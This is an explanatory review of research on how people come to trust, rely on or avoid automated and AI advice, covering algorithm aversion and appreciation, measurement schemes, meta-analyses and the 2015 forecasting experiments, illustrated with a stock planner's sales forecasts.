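# How workers' trust in automation and AI forms and changes with use

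## What are trust, reliance and algorithm aversion, and how are they measured?

Trust in automation is a field of research on why people depend, or decline to depend, on machines and software that do part of their work. It developed in the 1980s, as operators moved from controlling processes by hand to supervising automatic controllers. Since 2015, a second group of researchers, who study forecasters and people taking advice, has worked on a related problem called algorithm aversion, in which people choose a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. Both groups study a decision that workers with an AI assistant now face all the time, whether to hand the system a task, check its output or override it.

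A planner at a food wholesaler orders yoghurt once a week, and before each order she gets a sales forecast from software. This week she expects to sell 40 crates, but the software forecasts 60. Her *trust* is her belief, before anyone knows what will sell, that the forecast will turn out well. Her *reliance* is what she does with the forecast, so ordering 60 crates is reliance even if she has doubts. Turning on automatic ordering and leaving the yoghurt entirely to the software is *delegation*. The software's *reliability* is the share of weeks in which its forecast is right, within the margin the wholesaler accepts, and *calibration* is the match between that reliability and her trust. She *overrides* the software when she rejects or changes its number, and her *adherence* is the share of its recommendations that she follows.

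Trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. The planner may distrust the forecast but order 60 anyway because the supplier's deadline is five minutes away. She may also trust the forecast but never open it because logging in takes longer than guessing.

A widely used definition comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The planner is vulnerable because a bad forecast leaves her with spoiled stock or empty shelves. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude because others had defined it as an intention, or as the act of putting oneself at risk, and the findings had become hard to compare. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions,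 and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour alone will mistake the effects of workload, time pressure or *self-confidence* (a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system) for effects of trust.

Trust rests on information about what Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, especially its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why it was built and whether people are using it for that. The planner might trust the software because it has been right since March, because she knows that it takes last year's holidays into account, or because the company bought it specifically for fresh food. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. If the software is wrong one week, a planner who knows only its record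 cannot tell whether the week was unusual or the model is broken.

Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated in particular situations. Suppose a forecast is right in 90% of ordinary weeks but only 50% of weeks with a price promotion, and one week in four has a promotion. Overall reliability is then 80%. A planner who gives the forecast 80% trust every week matches that average, but she trusts it too little in ordinary weeks and far too much during promotions. She lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust that follows the particular function, moment or situation. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes.

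### Misuse, disuse and algorithm aversion

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways of getting reliance wrong *misuse* and *disuse*, and most later authors use these terms. Misuse is over-reliance. It can come from *complacency*, which is checking a system less than its reliability warrants, usually after a long run without visible errors. Lee and See cite the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers.

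Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one shift in a thousand, and the alarm catches every fault but also goes off in one in a hundred shifts without a fault. Over a thousand shifts, staff will hear about eleven alarms, and ten of them will be false. It is reasonable for staff to learn to ignore such an alarm, but they will then also ignore the real one. Parasuraman and Riley used a separate term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to how this affects the performance of the people who work with it.

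Misuse and disuse are kinds of behaviour, and each can have several causes. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes operators who do not notice that they have a choice, those who misjudge how good the automatic or manual option is, and those who knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result. Only some of these causes involve trust. More training might help an operator who misjudges the options, but it will do little for one who knows the machine is better and still prefers to do the job by hand.

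Algorithm aversion is a kind of disuse, but identifying it requires comparing the algorithm's performance with the person's own. If the planner's own forecasts are more accurate than the software's, she is right to ignore it, and this is not algorithm aversion. Many authors use the term more narrowly, for people who turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, as in the 2015 experiments where the term originated. The opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, is to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm.

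Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules, and the rules were usually at least as accurate. Grove and colleagues, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), came to the same conclusion from 136 studies. If that holds generally, experts who set a rule aside will be less accurate on average, which is why algorithm aversion seemed harmful. A particular override may still be right. For example, the planner may know that the school next door has closed for the week, and the software may not have that information.

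### Trust against self-confidence

Whether the planner hands the ordering over to the software depends both on how much she trusts it and on how good she thinks she is at the job herself. John Lee and Neville Moray found in 1994 that operators tended to use automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and tended to work by hand when their confidence was greater.

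The evidence came from a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators chose between automatic and manual control, encountered faults in the system, and rated their trust and self-confidence. Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, contains the same variance figures and describes a statistical model that combined the two ratings over time with each operator's bias. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave the same pattern.

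Those figures are high for a study of human behaviour, but they are not all due to trust and self-confidence. The model also included what the operator had been doing before, and people tend to carry on as they are. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) builds this tendency into the rule. An operator working by hand switches to automatic only when trust minus self-confidence (T − S) rises above a threshold θ, and an operator on automatic switches back only when T − S falls below −θ. Gao and Lee settled on a threshold of 0.27, so an operator with trust of 0.7 and self-confidence of 0.6 stays in their current mode, even if that is manual.

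Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who had run a later version of the plant in a separate experiment. Within a single four-minute trial, these people usually used automatic control either the whole time or not at all. A simulation with no threshold switched constantly between the modes and fitted the data very badly, while the full model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance. Gao and Lee had tuned some of the settings to fit those same data, so the figures show that the rule can describe such behaviour, but not that it can predict it.

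In this rule, self-confidence means how capable people feel, which may not match how capable they are. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Under the rule, they would do the work themselves, even though they would do it no better than the system.

Patton (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, provides some support from outside the pasteurisation plant. It reports three experiments, one with a simulated warehouse and two in which participants had to detect hostile ships. People used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence, though perceived workload also made a difference. All the tasks were simulated and lacked the targets, managers and liability of a real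 job. A planner who must answer for every wrong order may override a forecast that she trusts more than her own judgement or, to avoid blame, follow one that she trusts less.

### Three kinds of measure

The most direct way to measure trust is to have participants fill in a questionnaire about the system, sometimes after every trial and sometimes only at the end. According to Patton, researchers most often cite a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, but one review counted over 30 measures of trust, some of them physiological. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and questionnaires measure that attitude but not what the person will do.

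In an incentivised choice, participants learn that accurate forecasts will earn them a bonus, then choose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's will count towards it. The 2015 algorithm aversion experiments used this type of choice. A choice that can cost money is harder to dismiss than a rating, but it doesn't measure the strength of a preference, since someone who leans slightly towards the algorithm makes the same choice as someone who would never consider doing without it.

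*Weight on advice* deals with the cases in between. It is the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the whole distance:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The planner first estimated 40 crates, and the software's advice was 60. If she orders 50, her weight on advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If her first estimate is also 60, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so researchers learn nothing from cases where the person and the system agree from the start.

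Her weight on advice is 0.5 however many crates sell, so it also doesn't measure whether she was wise to move. If 60 crates would have sold, she went only half as far as she should have and is ten short. If only 42 sell, she has eight left over and would have done better to stay close to her first guess.

### Where the measures disagree

People who report more trust in a system use it only slightly more. Patton collected published correlations between rated trust and actual use and found an average of 0.15 (the discussion of the same results gives 0.13). At 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from studies with as few as six people.

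Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found a similar gap among professionals. Seventeen US military aviators did a simulated flight task with automation available for four subtasks. Neither their general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how they used it. They turned on the automation without being prompted more often in the fast-changing subtasks, and they were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their mental workload was high. With only 17 participants, a modest effect of trust could easily have gone undetected. The study also doesn't test Lee and Moray's rule, because its questionnaires covered trust and workload but not self-confidence.

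Trust explains much less here than it seemed to in the pasteurisation plant, probably in part because the two sets of figures come from different comparisons. Patton's average compares people with one another, and one operator's 7 on a rating scale may be another's 5. Lee's model used data from the same operators over time, allowed for their individual biases, and included self-confidence as well as trust. A change in one worker's trust may therefore be informative even where a ranking of workers by trust is not.

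Behavioural measures also disagree with one another, so the same sequence of decisions can be labelled differently depending on the scoring scheme. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and found three such schemes. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the person's first decision and the advice differ in correctness. The other two used the dominance view, which assesses whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

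| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
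| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has therefore relied appropriately under one view and over-relied under another. The choice of scheme can also affect how well a worker scores. Suppose a planner accepts every yes-or-no recommendation from software that is right 90% of the time. Her adherence is perfect, and 90% of her decisions are correct. Under the appropriateness view, she gets full marks for taking good advice but zero for keeping her own correct decision when the advice is wrong, because she never keeps it.

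Twenty of the 22 experiments had participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Both the appropriateness view and weight on advice require this initial answer. But plenty of workers see the system's number first and never form an independent one, so neither measure can be computed for them from ordinary records. Twenty of the studies also relied on novices, mostly crowd workers, rather than people with experience of the task. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI adds another difficulty, because its output often has no single correct answer to score against. A weekly sales forecast can be checked against actual sales, but two competent managers may never agree on whether a drafted letter to a supplier needed changing.

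## How much do people trust a system before they have used it?

In her first week with the forecasting software, the planner has no record to judge it by, so her trust depends on other things. She may trust machines in general, or a colleague may have told her that the software is good. She may think computers are good at forecasting sales, or the supplier may have promised that the forecast is right nine weeks in ten. To study these influences, researchers describe a system to people and measure how they respond before they learn how well it performs.

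### Giving advice more weight because an algorithm produced it

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some read that this was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 people's guesses. The advice was also within a pound of the person's actual weight, 164 pounds. Those told it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, and the others moved theirs 30%.

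Logg and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks:

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice, algorithm label | Weight on advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight, human advice from one person | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

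They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, with a possible bonus for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight.

Participants knew almost nothing about these algorithms, so the extra weight probably reflects the reputation of algorithms in general. Some kinds of algorithm also have their own reputation. Logg and colleagues point out that most people are comfortable with weather forecasts from computer models, which have been widely used for decades, while fashion advice from an algorithm is still new.

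People can favour an algorithm's advice and still make too little use of it. In a further experiment, 671 people learned that the human advice came from one person picked at random from 314, while the algorithm used the estimates of all 314. To be accurate, a person should give a single stranger's guess a weight of about 0.5 and the average of 314 guesses a weight of about 1. Participants gave the stranger's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, so they underweighted the algorithm by much more.

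The preference also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues offered 403 people a bonus for accurately estimating how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before making any estimates, participants chose whose answers would count. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but participants were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that people's use of automation depends on how much they trust it relative to their confidence in themselves.

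Logg and colleagues found that experienced professionals relied little on advice from either people or algorithms, so they were resisting advice in general more than algorithms in particular. The study compared 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs, with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the chances of three events, including Britain triggering its exit from the EU by a certain date. The online workers relied more on advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the online workers were more accurate with algorithmic advice because the professionals had largely ignored it.

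The comparison of accuracy rests on only three events, and the groups differed in more than experience (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example). But if the result holds more widely, a planner with twenty years of experience ordering stock may ignore new software for the same reason she ignores advice from a new assistant manager.

### Tasks that seem to need a person

People are more reluctant to use an algorithm when a task seems to call for intuition or feeling. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) describes an experiment with online advertisements for advice. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the advertisement for a human adviser and 1.6% on the one for an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

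They attribute this to a belief that machines are capable of logic but not of emotion or intuition. To test this, they asked people to predict a stock index with the help of an algorithm. Some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Other participants read one of the same two descriptions, but also read about algorithms that make art and music and understand emotions. For them, the gap almost disappeared (0.40 against 0.36).

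The dating advertisements and the attraction experiment by Logg and colleagues gave people different choices, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. In the attraction experiment, participants predicted how a stranger would rate a possible date, and the alternative to the algorithm was the average guess of 48 other people. The advertisements offered advice about the reader's own love life, and the alternative was a human adviser. Clicks also measure only interest, not how closely people would follow the advice.

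Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such conflicts in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they think that the AI is more capable and that the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Each effect size was a Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average response to the AI and the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual responses vary). A positive d favours the AI. The pooled d was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise.

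People prefer AI when they think it is better, but not when a task seems to require personal treatment. After excluding eight outliers, Qin and colleagues found an aversion to AI for tasks where it seemed more capable but personal treatment seemed necessary (d = −0.43). The aversion was about as strong for impersonal tasks where AI seemed less capable (d = −0.47). Proof that a system is accurate may therefore do little to persuade someone who wants to be treated as an individual.

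MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task for which people tend to prefer AI, which is good news for the planner. According to the same article, two people can see one system differently. A recruiter may regard ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants regard it as a judgement of them personally.

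Coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much personal treatment the task needed. The analysis therefore shows which kinds of task go with a preference for AI, but it doesn't directly show what participants were thinking. Qin and colleagues also tried ratings of how analytical or emotional each task was, but no combination that included these ratings predicted a preference for AI. This somewhat weakens the idea that emotion is what puts people off AI. The pooled studies also include the 2015 experiments in which people saw an algorithm make mistakes, so not all of them were about first impressions.

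### A small reluctance on average, and a smaller one in recent years

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, meaning that people slightly favoured humans over AI on average. Suppose people rate an AI or a human adviser from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The AI's average rating would then be about 0.3 points lower than the human's (0.21 × 1.5). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no preference.

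The average is also a poor guide to any one system. The prediction interval in *Descriptive Statistics*, the detailed results that accompany the paper, runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new study could plausibly find anything from strong aversion to strong appreciation.

Some of this variation depends on what people hear about the system's accuracy. When a study described the AI as worse than the human, d was −0.53. When it described them as equal, people still favored the human (d = −0.23). When it described the AI as better, d was −0.11, which is not clearly different from zero. A supplier's claim of high accuracy may therefore remove most of the reluctance without creating a preference for the software. More than 60% of the effect sizes came from comparisons that were not classified by performance.

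The effect also depended on the human's expertise. d was −0.27 when algorithms were compared with a human expert and 0.01 when they were compared with a non-expert. This probably explains part of the disagreement with Logg and colleagues, who mostly compared algorithms with ordinary participants. In operations and management, the field closest to the planner's job, d was −0.12.

The two meta-analyses differ on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots (−0.83), while Qin and colleagues found that people favoured physical robots more than software. Zehnle and colleagues had only 13 effect sizes for robots, so their figure could easily change with more studies.

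Responses to AI became less negative over time:

| Period | Effect sizes | All responses | Judgements such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no figure |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Most of the change came after 2019, when people judged AI to be about as competent as a human but still liked it slightly less and were slightly less likely to choose it. The studies in each period used different people and tasks, so some of the trend may reflect changes in what researchers chose to study. The newest papers date from 2023, too early to show much about how people respond to ChatGPT and its successors. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a third meta-analysis, used 287 effect sizes from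 more than 119,000 people and also found "a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI". It probably includes many of the same experiments, so its support is only partly independent.

Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that the reluctance shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their detailed results support this only weakly. The d was −0.14 in studies that measured behaviour, against −0.23 in the rest, and −0.16 in studies with real incentives, against −0.22 in those without. Both differences could be due to chance. Field studies were, if anything, slightly more negative (−0.25 against −0.21), but they supplied only 21 of the 440 effect sizes. The clearest difference was between studies in which each participant judged both the human and the AI (−0.38) and those in which each judged only one (−0.19). A worker whose employer has just installed a system often has no human alternative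 to compare it with, so −0.19 may be the better guide.

### Low expectations or plain dislike

A planner who avoids the software may think it forecasts badly, or she may simply dislike taking orders from a computer. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes a way to tell these apart. In this model, a person evaluates a piece of work after learning who produced it and seeing some evidence of its quality. The aversion is

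[τq / (τq + τη)] × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

Here μH and μA are the person's beliefs about the average ability of humans and algorithms, and cH and cA are how much they dislike choosing each. τq is the precision of their prior belief about the work's quality, and τη is the precision of the evidence they have about it. As the evidence becomes clearer, τη grows and the first term shrinks, because someone who can see that a forecast is good no longer needs to guess its quality from its source. The second term, which measures dislike, stays the same.

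Suppose the planner rates human forecasters 7 out of 10 for ability and software 5, and her dislike of software adds another 0.5 points to her aversion. If the evidence is as precise as her prior belief, her aversion is ½ × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the evidence is nine times as precise, her aversion falls to ⅒ × 2 + 0.5 = 0.7. More precise evidence could eventually remove all of her aversion except the 0.5 points that come from dislike.

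Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. Each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned 50p for every correct judgement. Some participants read that the answers came from economists, some read that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group wasn't told the source. One set of questions had clear mathematical answers, and the other called for judgement about policy. If low expectations cause aversion, aversion should be greater for the policy questions, where the quality of an answer ought to be harder to see. If dislike causes it, aversion should be the same for both sets.

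Antoniou found no clear aversion to chatbots. He subtracted the number of answers each person marked incorrect from the number they marked correct, giving a score from −5 to 5. Economists scored 0.26 higher than chatbots on the policy questions and 0.12 lower on the mathematical questions. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that aversion has disappeared. Antoniou calculated that the test on the policy questions had about a 52% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.34. For an effect as small as the average in Zehnle and colleagues' data, the chance would be roughly 25%. The policy questions may also have failed to make quality harder to judge, since participants judged those answers more accurately than the mathematical ones. The model is still useful for choosing a remedy, since a trial period with visible results would mainly help a planner who expects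 the software to be bad.

Among people in Antoniou's data who judged the chatbots' answers, each extra point of general trust in algorithms on a five-point scale went with a score about 0.6 higher, but this accounted for only 4% of the variation. A second measure, which averaged people's trust across six specific tasks, did not predict scores at all, and age, gender and education didn't clearly predict them either. Logg and colleagues similarly found that older participants followed algorithmic advice as much as younger ones, though people who were better with numbers followed it somewhat more. A manager who wants to know which staff will trust a new system would probably learn more by asking what they think of that system for that task than by looking at their age or general views on technology.

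### What people expect when the first mistake comes

In the studies by Logg and colleagues, people gave their answers before seeing how accurate the algorithm was. The 2015 algorithm aversion experiments are consistent with these studies. As Logg and colleagues note, participants who had not seen any results either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. The aversion appeared among people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes.

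Starting trust therefore affects both whether workers try a system and how they judge its first failure. If the planner's software is right in 90% of weeks and its misses are independent, there is a 41% chance of at least one miss in the first five weeks. A planner who expects a miss about every ten weeks can regard an early one as normal. If she started out believing that computers don't get sums wrong, the same miss may convince her that the software doesn't work.

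## Do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments in which people decided whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts. Some had first watched the model make forecasts, including bad ones. They were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though the model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every experiment.

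### The five experiments

In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer for a business degree (MBA). They read about real past applicants, including their test scores, interview quality and work experience, and estimated how well each one had done compared with their classmates, as a percentile. The model used the same information. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups:

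- The model group saw the model's forecast and the true result for 15 applicants.
- The human group made their own forecasts for 15 applicants and saw the true result after each one.
- The model-and-human group made their own forecasts and saw the model's forecasts as well as the true results.
- The control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then learned that they would make forecasts for ten more applicants and that each forecast within five percentiles of the truth would earn $1. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count towards the bonus for all ten.

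| Study | Participants | Task | Alternative to the model | Outcomes seen before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA applicants | own forecasts | 15 |
| 2 | 206 | MBA applicants | own forecasts | 15 (everyone saw both sets of forecasts) |
| 3a | 410 | airline passengers | own forecasts | 10 |
| 3b | 1,036 | airline passengers | own forecasts | 10 |
| 4 | 354 | MBA applicants | a Study 1 participant's forecasts | 15 |

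In the airline task, which Logg and colleagues later used, participants estimated where a US state ranked from 1 to 50 by number of departing passengers. They knew its population rank, its number of major airports and three other facts. Only one forecast counted for money, earning $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank it was off.

Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. In Study 3b, people who saw both sets of forecasts were off by an average of 8.3 ranks during practice, while the model was off by 4.4. Participants would have earned an average of 49 cents by betting on the model and 30 cents by betting on themselves.

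*Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, gives the number of people in each group of Study 3b who chose the model. The confidence ratings in the last two columns come from the 2015 paper and run from 1 to 5.

| Forecasts seen before choosing | Chose the model | Share | Confidence in the model | Confidence in self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | 145 of 267 | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
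| Own | 157 of 261 | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| Model's | 111 of 253 | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts, 57% chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own forecasts miss made no clear difference to people's choices. Studies 1, 3a and 4 also found that people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

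In Study 3b, 43% of people who had seen the model make mistakes still bet on it, compared with 57% of those who had not. "Abandon" is a strong word for a difference of 14 percentage points. Even among people who had never seen the model make a mistake, 43% bet on themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that algorithm aversion must have other causes too.

### Confidence in the model and in the human

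Seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that had a comparison group. Seeing the human's forecasts clearly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, even though the human made larger errors than the model. In a statistical analysis, lower confidence in the model explained part of the shift in choices, but changes in confidence in the human did not. However, participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have given the model lower ratings to justify not choosing it.

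Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. In Study 3b, people who had seen the model perform were still about half a point more confident in it than in themselves, on average, but most bet on themselves. This resembles the threshold in Gao and Lee's model, in which plant operators switch modes only when they clearly favour the other one. Forecasters may treat their own judgement as the mode they are already in.

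Study 2 showed that self-confidence affects the choice even when confidence in the model stays about the same. Everyone saw both sets of forecasts. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while the others faced stricter rules. Those with the easier target had more confidence in themselves (3.20 versus 2.67) and were less likely to choose the model.

### Is there an extra penalty for machines?

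Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake, but none of their studies compared identical mistakes. The model's errors were smaller than the human's yet reduced confidence more, which supports their argument. However, in every study except Study 4, the human was the participant, who knew the reasons for each bad guess and may have found it easier to forgive.

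In Study 4, the human forecaster was a stranger. Confidence in the stranger was 3.11 in the control group and 2.79 among people who had seen only the stranger's forecasts. Confidence in the model was 3.30 in the control group and 2.86 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. The drop was only about a tenth of a point larger for the model.

On another question in Study 3b, seeing forecasts cut people's expectations by about half, whether of the model or of themselves. The control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15.2 from it, and people who had seen only their own expected 8.4 from themselves. The true figures were 6.0 and 2.2, so people were still much too optimistic about both.

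Losing confidence in the model partly corrected an overestimate of its accuracy. In Study 1, the control group thought 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while the group that had seen the model perform thought 28% would. The model's average bonus was $1.78 out of a possible $10, so the true figure was about 18%. Participants who had seen the model perform were more realistic about it, but they were also more likely to bet on their own forecasts, which were that accurate only 14% of the time.

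Some participants had reasonable grounds for betting on themselves, given what they had seen. In Study 1, 90 people saw both their own forecasts and the model's for their 15 applicants. The model did better than 61 of them, and the other 29 did at least as well as the model.

Study 3a gave weaker evidence that people turn away from a model even after seeing it outperform them. The 92 people who saw the model do better than they did chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .111, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine). The same comparison showed a clear difference in Studies 1, 3b and 4. Dietvorst and colleagues had found some weaker results in similar studies before Study 3a, and they ran the much larger Study 3b to check that the finding was not due to chance.

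The all-or-nothing bet may also exaggerate how much people changed their minds. Suppose the planner would give her software's forecast a weight of 0.55 before seeing it miss and 0.45 afterwards. Her opinion has hardly changed, but if she has to choose one forecast, she may switch from the software's to her own. *Not So Averse After All*, by Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, replaced this kind of choice with a different measure in research on managers' forecasting. People also use algorithms more when they can adjust the forecasts, an option the 2015 experiments did not offer.

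The experiments were also very short. Participants in Study 1 saw 15 results in part of a 20-minute session, while the planner would need more than three months to collect 15 weekly results. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), people predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, and could get help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Their aversion to the algorithm decreased as they received feedback.

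### Replications and tests with matched errors

A direct replication found the same basic result. *Replication report resources* describes this 2021 experiment by Jung and Seiter as the only published replication of Study 3b. Among people who had seen no forecasts, 67% chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen ten rounds of its forecasts and their own. The gap of about 20 points was larger than the 13-point gap between the same two groups in the original study. When participants had only 12 seconds to decide, about 56% chose the algorithm despite having seen its errors, apparently because time pressure made them less confident in themselves.

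Neither the original study nor the replication tested whether people would react the same way to a person who made identical errors. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only whether it is labeled as coming from a person or an algorithm.

*Algorithm aversion?* (2022) describes such an experiment, with a task close to the planner's. At a German university, 389 participants forecast the next week's demand for a product from a chart of the previous 14 weeks. They then saw advice, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a colleague, and could revise their forecast. After each of two rounds, they saw how far off they and the adviser had been. The advice was off by about 5%, 11% or 15% on average, which made it better than, as good as or worse than a typical participant's own forecast.

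When the advice was only as accurate as the participants themselves, they gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the colleague's, although the researchers had predicted aversion to the algorithm. Participants generally did not report trusting one adviser more than the other. Their only reward was entry into a raffle for vouchers, so they had less reason to care about accuracy than those who could earn a bonus in the 2015 experiments.

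In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller also found no extra penalty for an algorithm's mistake. In each of ten rounds, their 87 participants decided how high to stack sandbags to protect a city from flooding. Everyone saw the same water-level forecasts, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants who followed the first forecast lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine forecasts were good. After the bad forecast, the weight participants gave the advice changed by about the same amount for both sources, and by the last round it had risen more for the algorithm. But with so few participants, the margin of error on the first comparison was about 0.27 in either direction. The average weight was only 0.36, so the experiment could easily have missed a large penalty.

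Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, had young adults choose whether to tie their pay to a human fund manager or an algorithm. After seeing errors, participants lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human, though they had trouble telling skill from luck. They cared about returns but had no strong preference for the human or the algorithm.

In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. But *Algorithm aversion?* reports that they did find aversion to the algorithm after it gave bad advice.

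*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that trust fell more sharply after a human partner's mistake than after a robot's. Participants built structures from blocks with guidance from either a humanlike robot or a person following a script, and the partner made a deliberate mistake in the second round. The difference may be due to participants trusting the human more from the start, and ratings of competence fell in a similar way for both. Guo measured trust with questionnaires, so the results don't show whether people would have stopped following either partner's instructions.

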